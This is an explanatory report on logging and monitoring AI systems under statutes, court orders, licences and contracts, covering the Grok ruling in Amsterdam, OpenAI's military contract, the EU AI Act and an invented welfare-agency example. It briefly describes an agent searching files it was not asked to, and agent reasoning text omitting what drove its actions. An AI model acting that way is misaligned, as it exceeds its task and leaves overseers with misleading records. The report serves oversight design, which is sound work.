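# Monitoring and logging of AI systems under legal or contractual restrictions

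## What is restricted, and who needs to know whether the rules are kept

Monitoring and logging of restricted AI systems means recording what an AI system does and examining the record to find out whether the organisation that runs it keeps to the conditions on its use. These conditions, called *restrictions*, can come from a statute, a regulator, a court, a licence or a contract. They range from a ban on generating undressed pictures of real people to a duty to show a model's name on screen once a product earns more than a set amount.

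Compliance is hard to check because the party that writes a restriction can rarely watch the system at work. An AI system may answer millions of requests a month, nearly all of them permitted, on computers the party does not control. People harmed by a forbidden request may never learn about it.

### Where restrictions come from

Many statutes restrict AI systems without mentioning them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, governs the processing of personal data, including photographs of recognisable people. In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), a judge applied it to Grok, the chatbot and image generator of the US company X.AI. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, had used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. Grok produced the video without verifying his consent, and the judge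 provisionally found a breach of the GDPR.

A court or regulator can then turn a general law into an order against a named party. The Amsterdam judge prohibited X.AI from generating or distributing sexual imagery with any function that undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. A regulator's order can also ban a company from using a technology for certain purposes. The settlement in *Federal Trade Commission v. Rite Aid Corporation*, announced in December 2023, bars the US pharmacy chain from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also resolved the FTC's charge that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 order by failing to oversee its service providers adequately.

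Orders also end, sometimes abruptly, so whether an act broke a restriction depends on when it took place. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 a US appeals court vacated an injunction that had barred the company Perplexity from letting its AI assistant shop on Amazon for users.

Software licences attach conditions to the right to copy and run a model. The Kimi K3 licence, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has two conditions that depend on size. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially. A product that uses K3 must display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*,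 traces the display rule to the licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2. Moonshot published K3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so a licensee can run it on its own machines, where Moonshot can't see the requests or accounts that would show whether a condition applies.

Outsiders sometimes notice uses of a model that its licensor cannot see. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched its new model, and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it. This does not establish a breach, since a display rule of this kind applies only above a threshold, but the discovery did depend on luck and curious customers.

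A supplier's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and customers usually accept it by using the model, as with Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. In Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, the customer also promises not to "allow others to use" the model for the listed purposes, which makes a business responsible for its staff and clients. The Llama 4 policy withholds rights to the multimodal models from companies and individuals based in the EU. Nobody could detect a breach of that term by reading prompts, because it concerns who the customer is. For models that people download, Meta relies partly on readers of its policies to report violations. It has more control over a platform it runs itself, and Meta (2026) warns developers who build for its AI glasses that it may disable their accounts.

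Procurement contracts are the last source, and in US federal purchasing, whose terms apply depends largely on how the agency buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the supplier's usage policy applies by default. An agency that orders from the General Services Administration (GSA) schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, gets the terms GSA accepted and can change little. A fully negotiated procurement leaves the most room for tailored terms but takes longer. "Other transactions", which the Pentagon used with four AI companies in 2025, fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and contain whatever terms the two sides agree on.

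Restrictions from these sources can conflict. A draft clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, it would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including usage policies. GSA published a revised version in June, which was still a proposal in July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it. A contract can also repeat a prohibition that is already in a statute. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that this leaves the law unchanged, but it can give the other party a remedy of its own, such as a claim for breach.

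### The parties and what each can see

The *operator*, which EU law calls the deployer, is the organisation that runs the restricted system for its own purposes. The *supplier* develops or provides the model and often writes the contractual restriction. The *host* owns the computers the system runs on. The *user* makes the request, and the *person affected* is whoever the request concerns or harms. An *overseer* is any party other than the operator with a right to check compliance, such as a supplier, an auditor, a regulator or a court monitor.

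One organisation can have several of these roles. X.AI supplied Grok and operated it as an app and a website, while X's companies offered it inside their social network. Offlimits began as an outsider with an ordinary user's access, but the judgment then gave it a right to written confirmation of whether and how X.AI had complied.

| Party | What it can usually see | Why it might prefer that nobody finds a violation |
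|---|---|---|
| Operator | Requests, answers and the purpose behind them | It faces the penalty, and the forbidden use may be useful to it |
| Supplier | Requests and answers if it runs the model; very little if the operator runs downloaded weights | It could lose a customer or have to admit that its safeguards failed |
| Host | Machines, traffic and paying accounts | It sells confidentiality and gains little from knowing |
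| User | Their own requests and reasons | They risk discipline or a closed account |
| Person affected | Often nothing until the harm arrives | Rarely any reason, though an investigation may expose private facts |
| Overseer | What others hand over, and what it can test from outside | It may depend on the cooperation of the party it examines |

The main difficulty is that the operator has the fullest view of what happened and why, but any violation is either its own act or its own failure of supervision. The person affected has the strongest reason to want the truth but the least access to it. The Rite Aid order is meant to correct both problems. According to *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, by the US privacy advocacy group EPIC, Rite Aid must accept independent third-party assessments and notify consumers when a surveillance system processes their biometric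 information. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that the company must set up a monitoring programme if it later wants to use such systems for certain purposes. The Amsterdam order relies more on the restricted party, because X.AI writes the account of its own compliance, although a false or empty account would expose it to the daily penalty.

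A party can be too far removed from an AI provider to know whether the rules are kept, even when nobody is hiding anything. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's proposed clause, the company would certify that its upstream AI provider complied with every provision, although its only agreement with that provider is a non-negotiable click-through contract.

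### Logging, monitoring, auditing and blocking

*Logging* means that the system automatically records events as they happen. Article 12 of the EU AI Act uses a similar phrase, "automatic recording of events". Someone still has to read the log to detect a violation. *Monitoring* means examining logs or live activity for signs that someone has broken a restriction. It may run continuously, with software doing most of the reading. *Auditing* means examining both the system's use and its monitoring at a chosen time, usually by someone from outside the team that runs the system. An auditor checks whether the log is complete and whether anyone followed up the alarms. *Blocking* means that a filter or an access rule refuses a forbidden request before the system answers it.

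A log is *tamper-evident* if changing or deleting its records leaves a detectable trace. An administrator with full control of the computer might still delete the whole log, and an overseer would then know that records were missing but not what they contained. A *tamper-resistant* log is hard to change. For example, a log on a locked-down machine may resist most attackers but give no sign when one succeeds.

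### What monitoring adds to a block

A block that worked perfectly would leave few violations to find, and operators often answer a complaint by describing their blocks. X.AI's lawyers, for example, wrote on 6 March 2026 that the company had installed input filters and other safeguards in January, and they "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted intimate images of real people without their consent. Offlimits made its video three days later. The companies had also told the court that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance, which the judge found hard to reconcile with their denial.

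When a filter mistakes a forbidden request for a permitted one, it lets the request through without raising an alarm, so a count of refusals cannot reveal these failures. Finding them requires a record of the requests the system answered. When Offlimits first reported its tests, the companies' lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, which are roughly the details a log entry would contain. The companies later repeated the prompts and reported that Grok refused them on X, but the Amsterdam District Court held that this did not dispel the doubt. A repeat test shows how one version of a system behaves at the time of the test, but not what the system did for another user the week before.

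Blocks also act only on the request itself, while many restrictions depend on facts outside it. A photograph and a typed instruction do not show whether the person in the picture consented. Someone reviewing a log afterwards has the same missing information but has time to check a consent register or ask the user for an explanation. Blocks may also fail to cover every route into the model. The judge could not see why X.AI's January safeguards applied to Grok on X and on the web but apparently not to the standalone app. A log that covers every route would record traffic that arrives through an unguarded one.

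The law limits how compliance with some restrictions can be tested. The companies behind Grok had not tried prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such a test is illegal, so they had no results to support their claim that Grok could not produce child abuse material. Examining real traffic would have given them evidence without making new images, though storing and handling what they found would raise other legal problems. X.AI was in a far better position to count these images than outsiders, who had to estimate. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

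Monitoring usually finds a violation only after the harm has occurred, so blocking suits uses that are easy to recognise and never permitted. But when the same request may be proper for one user and forbidden for another, a strict block would stop legitimate work. In those cases, reviewers can check the record later to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses.

### A running example

The following deployment and its numbers are invented. A public agency that pays welfare benefits licenses an AI tool that searches its case files and summarises what it finds. The contract prohibits only one use, which is compiling a profile of a named person who is not a party to an open case. The agency is the operator, and its caseworkers are the users. The company that sells the tool is the supplier and has a contractual right to check compliance. A cloud company hosts the system. Anyone named in the files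 may be a person affected.

The caseworkers make 1,000,000 requests a month, and 100 of those, or one in 10,000, are forbidden. Nobody in the example knows the figure of 100, but fixing it lets the reader work out how many violations each method would find. A reviewer who read 1,000 requests at random in a month would have about a 90% chance of seeing no violations (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905).

It also matters who is responsible for the 100. If a few caseworkers are looking up neighbours, the agency's managers have good reason to catch them. If a manager asked for the profiles, the people who run the monitoring may work for the manager it would expose.

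To find out whether the agency keeps to its contract, someone has to take these steps:

1. Turn the wording of the bar into a list of events that a computer can record.
2. Choose where to observe the system: at the caseworker's screen, in the agency's network, at the supplier or on the host's machines.
3. Build the log so that nobody can quietly alter or delete entries.
4. Establish that the logged model is the one that actually ran, and that no second copy is running elsewhere.
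5. Search the record for requests that look like violations.
6. Decide how suspicious a request must look before it raises an alarm, given how many innocent requests will look suspicious too.
7. Investigate each alarm and act on what the investigation finds.
8. Settle, before recording begins, whose consent the monitoring needs and which information must stay private or secret.
9. Give control of the monitoring to a party that can judge the operator fairly.
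10. Report the result with the degree of confidence that the evidence supports.

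## From the wording of a restriction to a list of events to record

Reviewers can search a log only for what its designers chose to record, so the designers start with the text of the restriction and work out what trace a breach of each phrase would leave on a computer. For a rule against use outside the licensed country, the obvious thing to record is the account's location. Intent leaves no trace, so if the restriction says "intentionally", the parties have to agree on something they can record instead.

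### What would show a breach

Restrictions on the content of a request or an output are the easiest to check. The Amsterdam order against undressing people with Grok is mostly of this kind. The typed instruction, the uploaded photograph and the finished video would show a judge nearly everything needed, except whether the person in the picture consented. All three already pass through the system, so recording them takes no effort from the user.

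Some restrictions depend on who the user is or where they are based, such as Moonshot's size thresholds and Meta's exclusion of EU companies. The evidence for these is in contracts, billing records and company accounts, and the log helps only by tying each request to an account. A network address gives a rough location, but it is weak evidence for a rule like Meta's, because an employee of a French company may be working from Boston, and a VPN can make traffic from Lyon appear to come from almost anywhere.

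A restriction on the purpose of use is harder to check, because people can use a system in the same way for different purposes. Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance. The software would compare a face with stored photographs in the same way whether the shop wanted to catch a shoplifter or greet a loyalty-card holder, so the two log entries would look alike. In the welfare agency, a request to summarise the files on Anna Visser could come from the caseworker handling her claim or from her former husband, who also works there.

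The log is usually weakest on what people do with an output. For example, a rule might let an AI system advise on a benefit claim but forbid it to decide the claim. The log ends when the advice appears on the screen. The caseworker may then weigh the advice against the file or paste it straight into the decision letter, but neither is recorded because the weighing happens in her head and the letter is written in another program.

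Operators can record some of this missing evidence. They can require a case number or a reason with each request, although users may enter a false one. They can also compare the log with other records, such as decision letters. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), similarly suggests in a non-binding guide to record-keeping that an employer using AI to assess staff for promotion could log the eventual decision and its justification along with the score. An operator can also have the AI system carry out the later step, such as sending the decision letter, so that the log records it as an action. But that gives the system more power, which is a bad idea if the restriction was meant to limit it to giving advice.

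### OpenAI's contract with the Department of War

The clauses of one published military contract differ in how readily they can be turned into events to record. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main clauses as of 28 February and the sentences that the company and the department, also known as the US Department of Defense, added by 2 March. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" but sets limits.

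| Term | What a log could record | What someone must still interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment only in the cloud | The data centre that handled each request | Very little |
| No use by the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a new agreement | The organisation behind each account | Whether a request on such an agency's behalf counts as its use |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Commands to a weapons system, and any human approval | Whether those rules require human control in that case |
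| No high-stakes decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval | The approver, the time and the material approved | Which decisions need approval |
| Private information in intelligence work only under listed laws, and directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose | The purpose and legal basis that the analyst entered | Whether the purpose is genuine and the legal basis sufficient |
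| No domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act (which limits military involvement in it) and other law permit | The user's unit and assignment | Whether an exception applies |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals | The people searched for and the data sources opened | "Intentionally", "domestic surveillance" and the applicable laws |

Only the first two rows come close to yes-or-no questions. OpenAI says the department "affirmed" the term on intelligence agencies but does not include it among the clauses it quotes, so an outsider cannot tell the term's wording in the contract.

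A log designed from OpenAI's summary of the deal would omit information needed to identify a breach of the contract. One of the three "red lines" in the summary is no use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control", so a command to an autonomous weapon could cross the red line without breaching the contract. The log would therefore need to record the command, the approval and the rule that somebody believed to be in force.

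The surveillance clause is the hardest to translate into events to record. It opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws" and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the opening words could either make the ban conditional on existing law or merely reinforce it. She reads them as leaving interpretation to the government, because the rest of the published text defines its limits in terms of laws and department policies. Anthropic had reportedly sought explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

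On this reading, a log could show that an analyst searched for an American without showing a breach, because the department would decide at the time whether the search was lawful. A contractor that disagreed would have to pursue a dispute, which Tillipman expects would take months or years to resolve. The log entry would still have to be useful by then, so it should include the legal basis the analyst relied on and the name of whoever accepted it.

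The log should also identify the version of the rules that the analyst applied. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. Tillipman objects that outsiders cannot assess how this provision works without the full agreement. If it works as OpenAI describes, a reviewer in 2028 would have to judge a search against the law of early 2026, and could not tell from a log that recorded only "lawful: yes" which law the analyst had applied.

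Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" narrows the ban and that the published text does not define "domestic surveillance". The parties could disagree about whether the ban covers only purposeful monitoring of Americans or also personal information that turns up as a by-product of a broader task. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of purchased phone-location data from the streets around a foreign embassy in Washington. The log would show the dataset, the question and an answer that mentions several Americans, but not whether the analyst wanted to know about them.

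The March addition helps a little because it extends the ban to deliberate tracking through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", and software can record when someone opens a purchased dataset. But the word "deliberate" again makes the ban depend on what the analyst intended. Courts do infer intention from conduct, and forty searches for the same American in a week would be good evidence of it, but a single search would be poor evidence even if the log were complete.

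Tillipman mentions two possible solutions: define domestic surveillance so that it covers foreseeable by-products, or adopt procedures that treat such outputs as regulated events. Under the second, every answer that contained information about an identifiable American would trigger a log entry and perhaps a review. Logging would then depend on the answer's content, which software can at least try to check, rather than on the analyst's intention. The list of events would be much longer, and most of them would be lawful.

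OpenAI says its cloud deployment, in which it runs the safeguards itself, will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It plans to do this partly with *classifiers*, programs that score text for the likelihood of a violation. The claim is plausible for the deployment term, since the company can see where its models run. A classifier could also flag requests that seem to track a named person, but it couldn't determine from the text whether a surveillance law authorised the search. The cleared OpenAI staff who work alongside the department might be able to ask, although the published clauses don't give them a right to an answer.

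### The fields of a log entry

Each log entry needs enough detail for someone who was not involved to reconstruct what happened. The following fields suit most restricted systems that answer requests in text.

| Field | What the entry contains | What it proves, and where the proof stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end, from a clock that the user cannot set | When the event happened, and so which rules were in force |
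| User | Account, role and organisation | Which account acted, though another person may have used the login |
| Model version | Name, version and settings | Which model the software reported, which may differ from the one that ran |
| Input | The prompt and any attached files | What the user asked for |
| Output | The full answer before anyone edits it | What the system produced, but not what the user did with it |
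| Tool calls | Each action outside the conversation, with its parameters and result | What the system looked up, sent or changed |
| Data sources | The files and databases opened, with their versions | What information was available for the answer, though the model may have ignored some of it |
| Human approval | The approver, the time, the decision and the material shown | That someone approved this material, but not that they read it with care |
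| Stated purpose | A case number or a reason | What the user claimed |
| Policy decision | The rule applied, its version, and whether the system allowed, refused or flagged the request | How the safeguards treated the request, but not whether they were right |

Most of these fields also appear in AESIA's list of common log contents, which includes the user's identity, the model and its configuration, the inputs and their source, the outputs, and any alerts. The bottom three rows matter more for monitoring a restriction than for ordinary fault-finding. For example, an engineer can usually work out why a summary was wrong without knowing why the user requested it.

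Each request's log entry should include the policy decision and the version of the filter that made it, even if the system allowed the request. If a filter lets a forbidden request through, the operator can then identify the version that made the mistake and look for similar requests from the same period.

The model version is often hard to record properly. A supplier may update a model without changing the name customers use to call it, so two entries with the same name could describe different software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of this problem. A company that builds a high-risk recruitment system on someone else's model is responsible for the system's compliance with the EU AI Act, but may lack the technical information it needs to demonstrate that compliance. A contract can secure some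 of this information by requiring the supplier to give each release a distinct identifier and return it with every answer.

The output field should hold the system's own words, even if a person later rewrites them. Draft One, from the US police-equipment company Axon, turns an officer's body-camera audio into a draft police report, which the officer edits and submits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft. Without it, a defence lawyer who found an error in the final report could not tell whether the software or the officer had introduced it, and a police chief could not check whether officers corrected their drafts or simply signed them.

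California's Senate Bill 524, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI-written draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage behind the report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true. In the table's terms, the law requires records of the output, the user, the data sources and the human approval. The signature proves only that the officer claimed to have reviewed the text, but comparing the report with the first draft gives a rough check on that claim. For example, if an officer submits fifty drafts in a row unchanged, a supervisor has reason to ask how carefully the officer read them.

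### Agents that call tools and other agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps. It may search a database, read the results, write an email and send it, and it may hand parts of the work to other agents. One user request can lead to dozens of actions, so a log with one entry per request would leave out most of them.

Each action therefore needs its own entry and identifier, plus the identifier of the action or message that caused it. A reviewer can then trace an email that should not have been sent back through the agent that sent it and the agent that asked for it to the person who set the task. Entries should also record whose permissions the agent used. If every agent in an organisation logs in under one shared service account, the user field is the same in every entry, and a reviewer can't use it to identify anyone.

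The links between entries matter most when agents divide a task. Suppose one agent in the welfare agency looks up a person's address, a second finds her employer and a third lists her relatives. The agent that assigned these lookups then combines the answers into a profile. A reviewer who saw the three agents' entries separately would find little to object to. To recognise the profile, the reviewer needs the instructions passed between the agents as well as their database calls.

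Agents also make it harder to tell who, if anyone, intended an act. A caseworker might ask an agent to check that a household's declared income is complete, and the agent might search the neighbours' files without being asked. The caseworker's request is permissible, so only the tool calls show the forbidden search. If the restriction bars "intentional" use, it's unclear whether anybody has broken it. A contract for agents would do better to bar the act itself and hold the operator responsible whether or not a person asked for it.

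Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a log can store that text. It helps reviewers find where a task changed direction. But the text is itself a model output and may leave out what led to an action, so reviewers should give more weight to the tool calls. The log entry for an approval has to contain the plan as the supervisor saw it. Otherwise, if the supervisor approved five steps and the agent took nine, the approval will seem to cover all nine.

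When an agent sends the letter or updates the case file itself, the log records part of what the operator would not see if the agent had only answered a question. The log still covers only the operator's own systems. If the tool belongs to another company, the log contains the request and the reply, but only that company knows what it did in between.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes logging compulsory for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to three purposes:

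- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a *substantial modification*, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose
- helping the provider, which this report calls the supplier, to monitor the system after sale
- helping the operator to monitor the system in use.

For most systems Article 12 goes no further. It does not list fields, and it says nothing about a user's reason for a request. The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. For these systems, the EU AI Act sets a minimum of four items:

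- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item supports a rule in Article 14(5) that an operator may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

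Under the third item, the minimum log need not contain the image from a search that found no match. If an officer searched a police database ten times for a private acquaintance and never found a match, the log would contain ten start and end times but no image of the acquaintance. To detect attempted misuse, an operator has to record more than Article 12(3) requires, and would then hold images of people whom the system never identified.

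Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of operators. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep.

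Each duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In a cloud deployment, the supplier and the operator might each argue that the other, or the host, controls the log. A contract should settle this by stating who keeps each log and for how long.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the postponed timetable, Article 12 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include biometric identification and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The retention duties take effect on the same dates. Guides written before the postponement, including AESIA's of December 2025, are still useful for the content of the duties but not for their dates.

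If the welfare agency were in the EU, it would have to consider Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A tool that only searches and summarises files might fall outside Annex III, but it might be covered if its summaries shaped decisions on claims. Either way, the bar on profiles comes from the contract, and a log that satisfied Article 12 might still lack the case number needed to check whether the bar was followed.

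### The two draft standards

Two technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international bodies write the technical specification and the European one adds a mapping to the Act's requirements. A company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

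Neither standard was final in early June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, already labels the international text "ISO/IEC 24970:2026". CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a publication date of 30 May 2027 for the European standard, about six months before the first of the Act's logging duties applies. Lagonsin's *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (2026) reports that the British standards body has already published EN 18286, a quality management standard that prEN 18229-1 cites.

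The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the logs, enough of how a system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An authority could use such a log to check whether a system complied with a restriction on its purpose, if the intended purpose is specific enough to compare with the record.

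The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a missing approval is an event to record. To do this, the software has to track when an approval is due, wait for a set time and then record that none arrived. If the log contained only the approvals people gave, the reviewer would have to notice the gap.

If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That could be far longer than six months for a person who discovers only years later that an official had compiled a file on her.

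The international draft deals more with how a system behaves. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which reproduces part of the November 2025 text, divides the triggers for a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The triggers include user requests and their outcomes, software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks and changes in the model's performance. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association that sells advice on the subject, the required contents are mainly details of errors and how the system handled them, with time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. An operator could follow all of this and still have no record of why a user made a request, because answering a forbidden request does not count as an error if the system works normally.

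According to the introduction to the same draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a reason to review a restriction's event list after the first few months. It is also a reason to limit who may shorten the list, since an operator could drop an embarrassing event by claiming it was uninformative.

### The welfare agency's event list

The agency's contract bars profiles only of people without an open case. This makes the designer's work easier, because a computer can check the case register to see whether Anna Visser has an open case. A ban on searches "for private purposes" would have depended on the caseworker's motives. The drawback is that Visser's former husband does not break this contract if he looks her up while her claim is open, though he may break other rules.

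The word "profile" still needs a definition. A caseworker who checks how to spell a landlord's name has not compiled one, and someone who collects his address, debts and family ties has. The agency and the supplier might agree that a profile begins when the tool combines information about one person from two or more files within 24 hours. That line is arbitrary, but both sides can apply it and get the same answer. The log would then have to contain these events:

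1. Each search that leads to a person, with that person's number in the agency's files, since two people may share a name.
2. The person's status in the case register at that moment, because a case may open or close the next day.
3. The case number that the caseworker entered, or the fact that they entered none.
4. Each file the tool opened about the person.
5. Each answer that combined information from more than one of those files.
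6. Any exception that a supervisor approved, for example to assess a claimant's household.

Because of the 24-hour window, the software must group entries by the person searched for as well as by the user. Otherwise a caseworker could build a profile by asking five small questions, none of which would count as a profile on its own.

Storing all this costs very little. If the prompt, the answer and the other fields take up 4 kB per request, about a page and a half of text, then 1,000,000 requests a month produce 4 GB of logs. Six months of logs come to 24 GB, which would cost 72 cents a month to keep in the cloud at an assumed price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month. The 100 forbidden requests would take up about 400 kB of each month's log.

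Copying every source file into the log would take more storage. With twenty files of 100 kB per request, the log would grow by about 2,000 GB a month, and storing six months of it would cost about $360 a month at the same price. The agency could avoid most of that by recording each file's number and version instead, as long as it kept the old versions.

Reading the log takes far more work. At one minute per request, a month's entries would take 16,667 hours to read, or full-time work for about 111 people.

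## Choosing where to observe the system

A request in the welfare agency passes through several organisations' computers. The caseworker types it into the agency's application, the agency's network sends it to the supplier's software, and that software sends it to a model on the host's machines. Someone could record the request at any of these points, but the choice of point affects what the record contains and who could prevent the recording.

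### What each place shows

| Place | What it shows | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's application | The user's login, the case number, the files opened, edits and approvals | Requests that reach the model by another route | The operator |
| Supplier's interface | Prompts, answers, and patterns across accounts and customers | The person behind a shared account, and what happens to the answer | The supplier, and the customer if the contract lets it opt out |
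| Integrator or reseller | Its own customers' requests, which the supplier may never receive | Requests through any other seller | The integrator or reseller |
| Host's cloud | Storage and computing used, services bought, locations and bills | Content, if the customer encrypts it or the contract bars the host from reading it | The host, though the customer can also move elsewhere |
| Network | Which service a computer contacted, when, and how much data it sent | The content of encrypted traffic, and anything sent from a private phone | Whoever runs the network |

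Only the application has both the case number and the live case register. The supplier would see a request to summarise the files on Anna Visser, but not whether she had an open case that day. Business software usually reaches a model through an *API* (application programming interface), which accepts requests from other programs. The agency's application could send every caseworker's requests under one account, so the supplier might not know who asked. The agency can fix this by attaching a coded user number to each request.

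Logging in the application has a weakness, because the operator controls the application. A manager who wanted profiles without leaving a trace could open a second account with the supplier and bypass the logged application. An overseer could discover this by comparing the application's log with the supplier's billing records. If the application logged 1,000,000 requests in a month and the supplier billed the agency for 1,000,300 across all its accounts, the overseer would need an explanation for the other 300. Some would be innocent, because software resends requests that time out. The application and the supplier should therefore record the same identifier for each request, so that the overseer can match the two lists entry by entry.

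Resellers complicate this, because the company that wrote the usage policy may not hold the records needed to enforce it. Microsoft's Azure cloud sells OpenAI's models, but OpenAI cannot access the prompts Azure keeps, according to an answer on Microsoft's public help forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025). Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, data retained from customers who use its Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service stays in Amazon's cloud, and data from Google's agent platform stays in Google's.

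Network monitoring can show that a caseworker's computer contacted an unapproved chatbot, which the application and the supplier's log cannot. Encryption hides what the caseworker typed until someone decrypts the traffic. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the network company Cloudflare decrypts requests to OpenAI's US and EU addresses inside the chosen region. An employer can also decrypt traffic at its own gateway if it manages the staff's computers.

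### How suppliers look for misuse

Large suppliers already search their customers' traffic for breaches of their usage policies, mostly with software. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API for this purpose. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and their classifier scores.

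Microsoft runs its own checks on the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. If its algorithms flag a possible violation, it may take a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for human review, according to Microsoft Tech Community, and it keeps the sample in the customer's region. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* limited reviewers to flagged material, which they opened request by request with a manager's approval. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, the company emails the customer after confirming a case, and the customer can usually explain or correct the problem before Microsoft considers suspending the service. This process suits a customer whose employee has misbehaved, but it also warns a customer that ordered the misuse itself.

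Customers with sensitive data can ask for *zero data retention*, an agreement that the supplier keeps no copy of prompts and outputs after answering. On Azure, customers can't turn this on in their portal and must apply for what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring, according to the volunteer forum moderator Sina Salam (2026). OpenAI also requires prior approval, and in return the customer becomes responsible for making sure that its users follow OpenAI's policies. This shifts much of the checking to the customer, which has the most to lose if anyone finds a violation.

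Software can still screen each request as it arrives, because screening doesn't require keeping the text. But the supplier can no longer connect requests or review them after a complaint. If a caseworker builds a profile of Visser's neighbour from five small questions, a screen that examines each question separately and then discards it will probably pass all five. Thirty days of retention would be more than enough for the agency's 24-hour rule, but it would not help if the neighbour complained after two months.

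Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review, regardless of the customer's agreement. Some API features, such as those that store files, are not eligible for zero retention. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, warns that a provider may keep abuse-monitoring logs, often for 30 days, even when the model itself is set to zero retention. An overseer should therefore ask which copies an agreement covers, because a copy it leaves out may be the only record outside the operator's control.

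### Compulsory retention for the most capable models

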